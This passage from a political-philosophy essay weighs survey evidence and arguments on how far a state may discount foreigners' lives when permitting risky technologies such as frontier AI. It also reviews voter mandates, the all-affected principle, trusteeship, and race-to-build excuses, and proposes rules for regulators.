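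The Esor experiment also compares foreign deaths with money, which is closer to a regulator's problem. Raising the war's yearly cost from 1% to 36% of GDP lowered support by only 8 points, much less than the deaths of 3 million civilians did. At today's GDP, the extra cost would be about $10 trillion a year, or $3.4 million for each of those civilians. That is about a quarter of the $14.2 million at which American regulators value a life at home. This calculation is as shaky as the one about soldiers, for the same reason, but it suggests that Americans who put their soldiers far ahead of foreigners might still pay a lot to avoid killing foreigners.

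### Enemies, soldiers and compatriots

People's answers to surveys about war reflect hatred of the other country as well as the victims' nationality. According to Preble, a 2013 poll found that nine in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of Iran. Some respondents who wanted to bomb Iran said this was because Iranians had celebrated the September 11 attacks, and one called Iranians cockroaches.

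Sagan and Valentino also tested a version with a peace deal. Under the deal, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would keep his spiritual role but lose political power, and he would not be tried for war crimes. About 41% took the deal, but 40% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Concern for American soldiers can't explain the preference for a strike, because the deal would have spared them too. These respondents either wanted revenge or cared enormously about removing Khamenei.

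Comparing bystanders of different nationalities is a cleaner test of how much nationality matters. The survey experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* described a fictional American operation in Afghanistan and varied the nationality of the civilians who would die. Americans were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones, and more willing to accept the deaths of Afghans than of people from a neutral country such as India. Hostility, or at least closeness to the enemy, therefore lowers the weight given to foreign lives, but it probably does not explain all of the discount. Many respondents valued compatriots much more even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic.

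Comparing soldiers with foreign civilians is also complicated because people may think that soldiers have agreed to take risks, and so be readier to spare the civilians. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) compared the United States, Britain and Israel and found that Israelis were the most likely to protect their own forces at the expense of foreign civilians. Israelis were also more nationalistic, and less inclined to think that their soldiers had consented to risk their lives. Lack of consent would apply to a conscript of any nationality, so part of what looks like a discount on foreign lives may be sympathy for people who had no choice about fighting.

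Whether people object to deliberate killing seems to depend on how researchers ask. In the 2014 surveys, nearly two in three Americans preferred an airstrike that would kill 500 Afghan villagers to a smaller one that would kill 20 but was half as likely to destroy the target, even when the story said the larger strike would hit the villagers' homes on purpose. But in six survey experiments by the political scientist Roblin, support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, the magazine Inkstick reports.

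The 2014 stories involved a chemical weapons plant, and respondents may have been too worried about it to give much weight to intent. Respondents may also have doubted what they read. In another version, 44% chose to kill 180 extra Afghans to improve the chance of hitting Taliban leaders whose deaths, according to the story, would have little effect on the war. Some of them may have assumed that killing the leaders would be useful anyway.

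In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen raise the further worry that reading such scenarios may change how people understand the laws of war. A respondent who sees a war crime listed among the president's options could reasonably conclude that it is allowed.

### Sharing money with foreigners

People treat foreigners much better when they are handing out money. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) analysed interviews with 63,788 people in 60 countries from late 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked respondents to divide an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Both strangers had the same standard of living, and respondents could not keep any of the money.

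The average share for the foreigner was 37.5%. Cappelen and colleagues show how to convert such a split into a weight. If each doubling of someone's money does them the same amount of good, the best division gives each person money in proportion to how much the giver cares about them, so *w* is 37.5 divided by 62.5, or 0.6. If extra money loses its value faster than that, at the rate OMB suggested in 2023, the same split implies a *w* of about 0.5.

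The average can mislead here, because many people don't discount at all. Across all the questions, which also covered family, friends, neighbours and people of the same religion or ethnicity, half the decisions were equal splits, and in 15% participants gave everything to the person closer to them. If answers about foreigners followed that pattern, a government that copied its typical citizen might set *w* at 1, while one that copied the average would set it at 0.6.

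The money was imaginary, so being generous cost participants nothing. But earlier work in the United States found that people's answers to such questions matched how they divided real money, and that those who split more equally gave more to national and international charities and less to local ones. Another problem is that participants were told to assume both strangers live equally well, so an American may picture someone in Canada or Germany rather than a farmer in Kenya.

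Government budgets imply a much lower weight. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, modelled a single world income tax set by someone who valued everyone equally. That tax would drastically shrink the gap between rich and poor, far more than foreign aid does. They also calculated how little the United States would have to value foreigners to justify giving only as much aid as it does. On average, a foreigner counted for 16% of an American, and a citizen of the poorest countries for as little as 1/2000.

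These figures combine how much Americans value foreigners with how much aid they expect to be wasted. A government with a *w* of 1 would give the same amount if it thought 84% of aid never reached anyone. For the poorest countries, the waste would have to be an implausible 99.95%. Like Britain's spending on Concorde, an aid budget doesn't show how much weight a government would give to foreigners whom its own companies might kill.

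| Study | Who chose | Trade-off | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGlobalRights | Americans, 2014 | 200 Afghan civilians or 5 soldiers | about 0.025 |
| Sagan and Valentino | Americans, 2015 | 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians, or 20,000 soldiers | between 0.01 and 0.2 |
| Dill and Schubiger | 3,000 Americans, 2017 | 3 million civilians or 20,000 soldiers | about 0.007, or 0.6 if people react to proportions |
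| Cappelen and colleagues | 63,788 people in 60 countries | $1,000 between two strangers | about 0.6 |
| Kopczuk and colleagues | US government | Aid budget | 0.16 on average and 0.0005 for the poorest, if no aid is wasted |

### Support for policies that cost money at home

Many voters in rich countries say they would accept a policy that costs them money and helps people abroad. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to polluters and pay every adult on earth an equal share of the proceeds. Respondents learned that a typical person in their country would lose money, but 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the plan. About as many supported a plan to redistribute money within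 their own country.

Fabre and colleagues tested whether people's stated support for the plan was sincere. In one test, respondents said how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones, so nobody had to admit to opposing the plan. Support did not fall significantly. In another, respondents could sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. About as many Americans were willing to sign as had said they supported the plan, while European support dropped by 7 points to 69%. Signing a petition is still a much smaller commitment than paying a tax. The World Inequality Lab (2025) announced similar support from a newer survey in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

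None of this gives a value for *w*. Someone may support the plan because it protects their own children from climate change, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much they would pay for foreigners' sake. People also seem to care whether other countries do their part, since majorities were willing to increase foreign aid only on certain conditions, such as other rich countries giving more too.

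Survey answers depend a great deal on how the question is worded. Fabre and colleagues asked at which levels of government climate policy was needed, and let respondents choose several. The share who chose the global level ranged from 70% in the United States to 94% in Japan. Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the government should protect the environment at home *rather than* the global environment, and on average people agreed that it should. They agreed more strongly that it should help the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere.

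Even people who split the $1,000 equally tended to agree. They may have been inconsistent, but they may instead have been thinking of a division of labour between states, like Goodin's. If so, a survey about what governments should prioritise will make citizens look more partial than they are.

### Do people distinguish killing from failing to save?

The important question for the philosophical dispute is whether citizens would let their government discount foreigners when it kills them or only when it declines to help them. To answer it, an experiment would have to vary separately whether the victims are foreigners or compatriots and whether the state kills them or fails to save them. None of these studies does that. In the war surveys American forces kill the foreigners, in the division of money nobody is harmed, and the carbon plan combines cutting harmful emissions with giving people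 cash. Surveys about sharing vaccines could not settle the question either, because a country that keeps its doses does not infect anyone.

The weights from the war and money surveys are not fairly comparable, because the war surveys set foreigners against soldiers in mortal danger, while the money survey set them against a stranger who was doing fine. Statists such as Miller and Nagel would expect more equality in killing than in giving. Taken at face value, the surveys show the opposite, with foreigners given a weight of around 0.025 in the questions about Americans killing Afghans and around 0.6 in those about handing out money.

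Some of the evidence fits the statist view better. Dill and Schubiger also asked about air attacks on Esor that put no American soldiers at risk. Support was about 31 points lower for an attack that would kill about 2,000 civilians than for one that would kill one or two, but only 20 points higher for an attack that would contribute crucially to victory than for one that would hardly contribute at all. Americans seem to object strongly to killing foreigners when they don't have to choose between foreign lives and those of American soldiers. This situation is also closer to that of a government whose companies endanger people abroad for profit.

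In some of the interviews that Cappelen and colleagues analysed, respondents had to divide the money as they thought morally right, and they favoured compatriots almost as much as other respondents did. By contrast, many of the Americans in *Weighing Lives in War* thought their preference for compatriots was morally problematic. People may therefore think that favouring compatriots is acceptable when giving money but not when killing, though the two surveys differ in too many ways to be sure.

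A better experiment could use the two rules about the Texas plant and the vitamin in flour. Each respondent would judge one rule. For each rule, half the respondents would read that the 100 people at risk were Mexicans and half that they were Americans. If citizens are statists who accept the duty not to kill, nationality should affect their judgment of the vitamin rule but hardly affect their judgment of the plant rule.

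To be relevant to frontier AI, the experiment would also need to involve an improbable and unintended danger, which none of these studies includes. It could also cover consent. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) tested whether Americans care whether local people agree to a military intervention. A similar design could test whether they care whether Kenyans agree to a risky technology.

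### Differences among citizens

People within the same country disagree about how much foreigners are worth. In the 60-country survey, country of residence explained only about 8% of the variation in how people divided the money. Women and younger people shared more equally in almost every country. Graduates shared more equally than non-graduates in rich Western countries, but in poorer countries they favoured people close to them more.

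Views on killing foreign civilians also vary with politics. Supporters of a nuclear strike on Iran were more likely to be Republican, older and in favour of the death penalty. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports on six studies in Israel and the United States led by the psychologist Julia Elad-Strenger. Participants read about a country that had been attacked and was about to strike its enemy's headquarters in a populated area. In most of the studies, they gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept. People on the right consistently accepted more deaths than people on the left.

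The gap remained when both countries were fictional and participants judged the strike as neutral observers. These observers had no compatriots to favour, so a high number from them can't reflect a low *w*. The researchers found that the gap came mainly from how much people cared about harm to individuals, and less from loyalty to their group. Some of the apparent discount on foreigners in other war surveys may likewise be a general tolerance for killing bystanders, which would also appear if the surveys asked about compatriots.

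### From attitudes to policy

Surveys can help a government find out what its citizens want it to count, for instance if it values foreign lives at what citizens would pay to protect them. The choice of survey would then often decide the policy. Moving the sea test away from the islanders at a cost of $100 million is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.014. The Afghan experiment gives a *w* above that threshold, but the Esor experiment, read literally, does not. The $2 trillion delay in the running example needs a *w* of 0.14. The division of money gives a *w* high enough to justify the delay, but the Afghan experiment does not.

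What citizens want does not determine what their government may do to outsiders. In November 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7% wished that Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015, those figures had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%. If public opinion determined what the United States was permitted to do to the people of Hiroshima, the answer would have depended on the year of the poll, even though nothing about the bombing or its victims had changed.

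Officials can object that they must win elections before they can protect foreigners, and a minister who counts every foreign life in full may lose office to someone who counts none. This is a good reason to begin with rules that are worth their cost even if only domestic lives are counted. But voters leave politicians more room than this implies. Many Americans would back a president's wartime decision that they would not have made themselves, and some would presumably back a decision to spare civilians too. In the experiments by Fabre and colleagues, a candidate who endorsed the carbon plan did not lose a significant share of the vote, and in France might have gained as much as 11 points.

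A lack of public support also excuses some failures better than others. It partly excuses a president who cannot get an AI safety law through Congress. It is a much weaker excuse for approving a loan guarantee that helps a company spread a dangerous model abroad, because the president could have refused.

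## Whether voters can authorise risks to people who have no vote

A president who signs that loan guarantee may say that voters elected him to do it. He is then claiming more than that they would have punished him for refusing, because he treats their wishes as a permission:

1. A government is its citizens' agent.
2. An agent should serve its principals as they wish.
3. So a government may favour its citizens over outsiders as far as its citizens wish.

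On this argument, voters set *w*. If they want a technology whose dangers fall mostly on people abroad, the government may let companies build it.

### What voters will accept and what they may permit

Two works by American legal scholars come close to this argument. Goldsmith (2003), in *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty*, answered critics who blamed the United States for staying out of the International Criminal Court and for not intervening in Rwanda. Cosmopolitans had begun to assign duties towards foreigners to governments, because these duties demand too much of individuals. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought that good institutions could do what is right even if no citizen was perfect. Goldsmith replied that a democracy cannot easily act on concerns that its voters barely feel, and that this limits the duties it can have.

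His examples are all ways of helping foreigners: treaties that leave a country worse off overall, and military interventions in which it spends money and loses lives. He accepts that states can be morally responsible for what they do, and his argument has less force against a duty to restrain a state's own companies, since democracies regularly regulate industries.

Eric Posner and David Weisbach set a similar limit in *Climate Change Justice* (2010), arguing that a climate treaty must leave every country that joins it better off by its own judgment. When critics attacked this as a moral principle, Posner and Weisbach replied in *International Paretianism* that it was only a "feasibility constraint". They compared it to designing a tax. A government that asked people to report their incomes honestly but never checked would collect very little, however fair the tax was.

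Jamieson (2013) objects in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and the Road Ahead* that the principle rules out almost nothing if a country's interest is whatever the country thinks it is. If interest means economic interest, the principle is false, because countries often act against their economic interest. California, for example, had spent $4 billion over 34 years to execute thirteen prisoners.

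Even if Posner and Weisbach are right about what voters will accept, voters' refusal to accept a better policy does not make it permissible for their government to adopt a worse one. Posner and Weisbach did not claim that it does. They called it unethical for a country to stay out of a climate treaty to benefit from other countries' sacrifices. They also suggested that leaders may have some "agency slack", meaning room to do the right thing for the world when they know their own voters will not punish them. A leader who has that slack can't claim that voters made restraint impossible.

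### What voters can hand over

The usual reply to the argument from a mandate, which Beitz made to Kennan, is that people cannot give their agent a permission they do not have themselves. American courts apply a similar rule. During the Civil War, Congress banned trade with the Confederacy, and a New Yorker named Grossmayer acquired cotton through an agent in Georgia. The US Supreme Court refused his claim to the proceeds. It held that the agent could not lawfully buy for him what he could not lawfully buy for himself, and that his later approval made no difference, since "a transaction originally unlawful cannot be made any better by being ratified". By the same reasoning, a government that endangers foreigners cannot make this permissible by winning an election afterwards.

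The reply that voters cannot pass on a permission they lack works well against authorising killing, because no citizen may kill a Kenyan farmer for money. It works less clearly against authorising risk, because people may impose some risks on strangers. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly one for every 30,000 drivers, and few people think a careful driver wrongs every pedestrian she passes. Voters therefore have some permission to pass on, and a defender of the mandate could say that 340 million small permissions add up to a large one.

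Citizens' individual permissions to impose small risks on others do not add up to permission for a risk this large. In the running example, the 790,000 expected deaths abroad come to about one for every 430 citizens, some seventy times the figure for a year's driving. Drivers also run the risk of being hit when they walk. It is doubtful that such permissions can be pooled at all, since a hundred neighbours who may each play music softly at midnight may not combine their permissions and hire a brass band.

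An election can also waive the voters' own claims. If most compatriots accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death in return for the technology, their vote partly justifies the 34,000 expected deaths at home. To some extent this holds even for those who voted against, because they had a say and may win next time. But the voters could not waive the farmer's claim.

The best defence of the mandate is that governments do many things no private person may do, such as taxing and imprisoning people, so their powers cannot all be permissions that citizens held beforehand. This is true, but those powers apply mainly to people who live under the state's laws and are protected by its courts and usually its elections. A state may conscript its own citizens, but Goodin's cases show that it may not conscript foreigners abroad. Its powers are limited even at home. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) suggests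 that there are some things no democracy may do, such as take people's lives without due process of law.

So voters can authorise their government to expose outsiders to modest risks of the kind that people everywhere impose on each other, but wanting the benefits of a larger risk isn't enough to authorise it.

### A vote for everyone affected

If the trouble is that outsiders have no vote, one remedy is to give them one. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin defends it against the view that democracy is just a way for an existing community to govern itself, whoever belongs to it. He says that, on that view, nobody could have demanded votes for women, workers or African-Americans in the name of democracy. A critic can answer that those people had to obey the laws they had no part in making, whereas Kenyans don't have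 to obey American laws.

Under this principle, nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the result was known. The farmer in Kenya should have a vote if voters are going to permit the technology, because it would endanger her, but it seems she needs none if they are going to ban it. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That is nearly everyone, so he concludes that the ideal would be a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He doesn't mind including people with no stake, because he expects them to vote at random and cancel each other out.

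Outsiders would cast about 96% of the votes in the running example. Some philosophers would give more voting power to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss that proposal in *The All Affected Principle*, along with one by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would give everyone an equal stock of voting power to spread over decisions as they like. Neither proposal would change the outcome much here. If each compatriot's vote counted ten times as much because compatriots stand to gain or lose more income, outsiders would still have about 70% of the voting power. Under the equal stock, the farmer would have to decide how much of her influence over Kenyan schools and roads to give up for a say on foreign software.

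Nobody could run such a vote soon. Goodin grants that sovereign states would resist it, that language would be a barrier, and that it might be undesirable while people care so little about strangers. Many outsiders also live under governments that would not let them vote freely. *Equity, Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* treats the all affected principle as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, not as a design for institutions. On that reading, the farmer has a legitimate complaint, but the principle does not specify how anyone should meet it.

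Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) proposes, as a fallback, compensation under international law for people harmed by decisions in which they had no say. Compensation is a reasonable second best for fumes or a diverted river, but it is useless after a catastrophe that leaves no one to claim it.

### Justification to people a state coerces

The Canadian political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a democracy must justify its use of force to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. Like Nagel's critics, he counted turning migrants away as coercion, so he thought that a state may not settle its border policy alone. David Miller replied that keeping someone out of one country is not coercion, because it only prevents her from doing one thing and leaves her other options open.

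Abizadeh's test is too narrow for dangerous technology, whoever wins that dispute. Someone who poisons a river does not coerce the people downstream, since he gives them no orders and makes no threats. The farmer in Kenya is in the same position as those people. The state would use force to keep Kenyan agents out of a laboratory, so it may owe Kenya a justification for using force. But that justification would address the danger only indirectly, and it would be strange if the farmer's claim depended on whether anyone had tried to rescue her.

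The proposal would be somewhat easier to carry out than a world vote, because two countries that share a border can run a joint commission on it. But a commission on a technology that endangers everyone would have no such obvious set of members.

### A duty to hear and weigh

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti asks for less. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares a state in earlier times to the owner of a large estate, cut off from the neighbours by rivers or deserts. A state today is more like the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower block, who decides what to do at home but has to consider the people next door. He argues that states should likewise take account of how their policies affect foreigners. Benvenisti (2011) had already said that they should do so even where no treaty requires it.

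Benvenisti wants foreigners to have a voice and governments to give reasons. A state that has listened may still put its own people first. The word "trustee" is unfortunate, because colonial powers used to call themselves trustees for the peoples they ruled. Benvenisti replies in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) that his version of trusteeship is the opposite of theirs, since it invites foreigners into a state's decisions and gives no state a licence to intervene abroad.

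Existing law gives some support to Benvenisti's theory that states are trustees of humanity. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on his research project maintains that states already have such obligations in several fields, often without acknowledging them. The International Court of Justice also used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 climate opinion, and Benvenisti's *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory. But the Court was discussing future generations, so the phrase is little help in deciding which living foreigners a government must listen to.

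This is the only one of the three proposals that governments could adopt next year. Anyone, including a foreigner, may already comment on a proposed American regulation. World Trade Organization rules usually require a country to notify others of draft technical standards that might affect trade, and to take their comments. If foreign manufacturers can get a hearing about trade, foreigners whose lives are at stake should be able to get one too.

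| Proposal | Who has standing | What they get | Could it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodin's all-affected principle | Almost everyone alive | A vote | No |
| Abizadeh's coercion test | People the state coerces | A part in justifying the coercion | For shared borders, perhaps |
| Benvenisti's trusteeship | Foreigners whom a policy affects | A hearing and reasons | Yes |

A government can hold a hearing and then do what it had already planned. Even a regulator who gives foreigners' lives zero weight could comply fully with Benvenisti's procedure. The procedure therefore needs a limit on what the government may decide after the hearing, and the duty not to kill provides one.

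### Three kinds of instruction on AI

Polls give some idea of what American voters want. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports that 80% chose the rules and about one in ten chose speed. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 58% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21% that it would do too much.

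These surveys predate most of the models now in use. They also grouped catastrophe with other worries, such as privacy, and nobody who answered had to pay for the rules. Elections show voters' views on AI even less clearly. Trump won in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, but few people can have voted on that alone.

Suppose first that voters want strict rules. Both the government's mandate and its duty not to harm outsiders then count against regulating companies leniently. Strict rules could still leave people abroad worse off if they delay medicines. But voters who restrain their own companies are withholding a benefit from those people, and a statist thinks a country is freer to do that than to endanger them. A cosmopolitan would want to count the deaths from the delay before agreeing.

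If voters want speed instead, their wish may settle how much risk they run themselves, which jobs to put at risk and how to spend the revenue, but it does not settle what happens to the farmer. An official who believes this is in an awkward position, since few people want ministers to overrule the public whenever they object on grounds of conscience. It is safer for a legislature to set limits in advance, as constitutions do to protect minorities at home. Until it does, an official can at least avoid adding to the danger, for instance by refusing a subsidy.

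When voters have given no clear instruction, the government has to guess what they want. A lawyer who can't reach her client shouldn't assume that he wants her to gamble with someone else's money. Similarly, a government without instructions should prefer measures it can later relax, such as testing and audits, to a choice that nobody could undo. A long ban would also be a large decision to take without instructions.

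The United States seems closest to this third case, and its main response so far is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the six signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

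In December the companies accepted deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then they are also to announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have independent board members review its compliance by then. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadlines carries no penalty. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

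Outsiders gain something from this, because a control that stops a model from breaking into other people's systems protects an Australian health portal as much as an American one. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and none of the reported milestones requires anyone to estimate harm abroad or consult the people who might suffer it. Because the accord is a voluntary deal and not a regulation, there was also no comment period in which foreigners could have objected.

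### Countries that build no frontier models

Governments without frontier AI developers complain that other countries make the rules without them. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, most of them in the developing world, took part in none.

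The 2009 climate negotiations in Copenhagen are a warning, because small island states had seats at the conference but very little influence over what would happen to them. Jamieson describes how the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the final text of the Copenhagen Accord behind closed doors, after nearly two hundred countries had spent two years drafting. The other delegates were furious, and the conference only agreed to "take note" of the result. The members of the Alliance of Small Island States produce about half a percent of the world's emissions, and many of them may disappear under the sea.

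People outside the leading countries also have doubts about the regulators. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the typical country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China (*How People Around the World View AI*).

Outsiders would not necessarily vote for stricter rules. In 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a UN resolution, drafted by China, on helping poorer countries to build up their own AI. Many of these governments fear being left without AI at least as much as they fear its dangers. A regulator who claims to protect outsiders should ask which they fear more.

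Forums where governments could consult other countries about these risks are beginning to appear. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member state. That September, however, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised global control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

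Disclosure would help outsiders most, since a government can't object to a danger it hasn't heard of. But the G20 is a group of large economies. Kenya would be represented only through the African Union, which has 55 member countries, and a small Pacific island country might not be represented at all.

### If a rival would build it anyway

A government that has no mandate from outsiders may argue instead that it has to allow the risk, because if its companies hold back, a rival country's companies will build the same technology, perhaps less carefully, and outsiders will be no safer.

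Posner and Weisbach argued similarly that Americans were not to blame for failing to cut emissions, because cuts by one country alone would achieve nothing. Farber (2012), in *Climate Justice*, disputes both the factual claim and the moral conclusion. Any cut reduces or delays some damage unless other countries emit more to make up for it. Courts, like Barry, also reject the excuse. If two people carelessly start fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, both people are liable.

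Firefighters who light a small fire to stop a large one are not careless, and people whose land they scorch may have little to complain about if it saves the valley. An excuse for going ahead with a risky technology must likewise show that doing so *reduces* the total danger, which depends on how a rival responds.

Suppose the state's own technology carries the usual 1-in-10,000 risk, and a less careful rival's would carry a 3-in-10,000 risk. The table gives the total risk to outsiders in points of 1 in 10,000, and each point means about 790,000 expected deaths among them.

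| What the rival would do | Total risk if the state holds back (per 10,000) | Total risk if it goes ahead (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Build, but give up if beaten to it | 3 | 1 |
| Build in any case | 3 | 4 |
| Build in any case, and cut corners to catch up (raising its own risk to 5) | 3 | 6 |
| Build with a chance of only 1 in 4, and give up if beaten to it | 0.75 | 1 |

Going ahead makes outsiders safer only in the first row. The state's progress must make the rival's project less likely or less dangerous, and that reduction in risk must exceed the risk the state's own project adds. The rival's existence, or even its recklessness, isn't enough. Companies in the United States and China have been racing for years, and it is hard to believe that either country would give up because the other built a particular model first. It is more plausible that the leader could use its lead to slow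 down and make the technology safe, and then share what it had learned. That would help if the leader did slow down.

The government must also have tried milder means, such as better security against theft or an agreement with its rival that both will hold back. Each rival can make the same argument about the other, and when both act on it, each uses the other's haste as an excuse for its own. Unless a government has offered to stop if its rival stops, it does not know that it has no other choice.

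Sometimes a government's real fear is that its rival will become more powerful. That may be a good reason to compete, but it is mostly a reason for the country's own citizens to accept the risk. A Kenyan may not much mind which great power leads, but would face a risk of death from their competition. Except in an emergency like the one Britain faced in 1940, the argument therefore rests again on gains at home.

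Even a sound excuse justifies only what the race requires. It might excuse building a model quickly, but not skipping a week-long test or releasing a consumer product that doesn't affect the rivalry. The state would still owe outsiders whatever safety it could provide without losing its lead. It would also owe them an honest account of the evidence about the rival, continued efforts to end the race, and a halt once the excuse no longer held.

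### What a statist could ask of a regulator

A statist who accepts the duty not to harm can let voters decide nearly everything about how the gains are used. The regulator would need three further rules for dealing with danger abroad.

The most important is a ceiling on the risk to outsiders that applies however large the gains at home, such as tax revenue. It would have to cover all the state's companies together, because many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose lawmakers set the ceiling at a 1 in a million risk of death a year for each outsider, the strict end of the range that Hansson reports for ordinary hazards. That would still allow nearly 8,000 expected deaths abroad each year, and the technology in the running example would impose a hundred times the permitted risk. The regulator could make an exception if going ahead lowered the total risk to outsiders, as in the first row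 of the table, or perhaps if the people exposed received a fair share of the benefits.

Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model to one part in a million, so in practice the ceiling would work as a burden of proof. A company would have to wait until it could show, through tests, outside audits and a record of incidents, that its model stayed well below the level at which a catastrophe was plausible. The companies will object that no evidence could satisfy such a standard. They may be right about some models, which is a reason to start with the most dangerous capabilities and to state in advance what evidence would be enough.

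The regulator would also publish an estimate of deaths abroad beside the domestic total. This does not commit a government to any particular value of *w*, but it stops officials from approving a danger without considering most of it. If no estimate is defensible, the regulator could instead list the kinds of accident that might cross the border and how many people each could reach.

Finally, the state would notify the governments of people at risk and answer their objections in writing. Some details must stay secret, as with the recent discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The White House said the discovery posed no immediate and widespread threat, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain. A statist's rule would extend such warnings beyond close allies to any country whose people were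 in serious danger, with as much detail as was safe.

A cosmopolitan would keep these rules and add others. Even for risks below the ceiling, the regulator would have to count each foreign death in full, so that it could not reject a cheap precaution merely because the people it protected were foreigners. The cosmopolitan would also want poorer countries to share in the benefits, and a body in which outsiders had some power to decide. A few cosmopolitans would drop the ceiling, if they think that only total deaths matter and that the technology would save more people than it endangered.

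A realist would start from the national interest. In the running example, the 34,000 expected deaths at home already justify strict rules, and a realist could support notifying other states that would do the same in return. But the ceiling would protect only compatriots, and the government would hear objections only from countries able to act on them, so the islanders near the sea test would be left with no protection.
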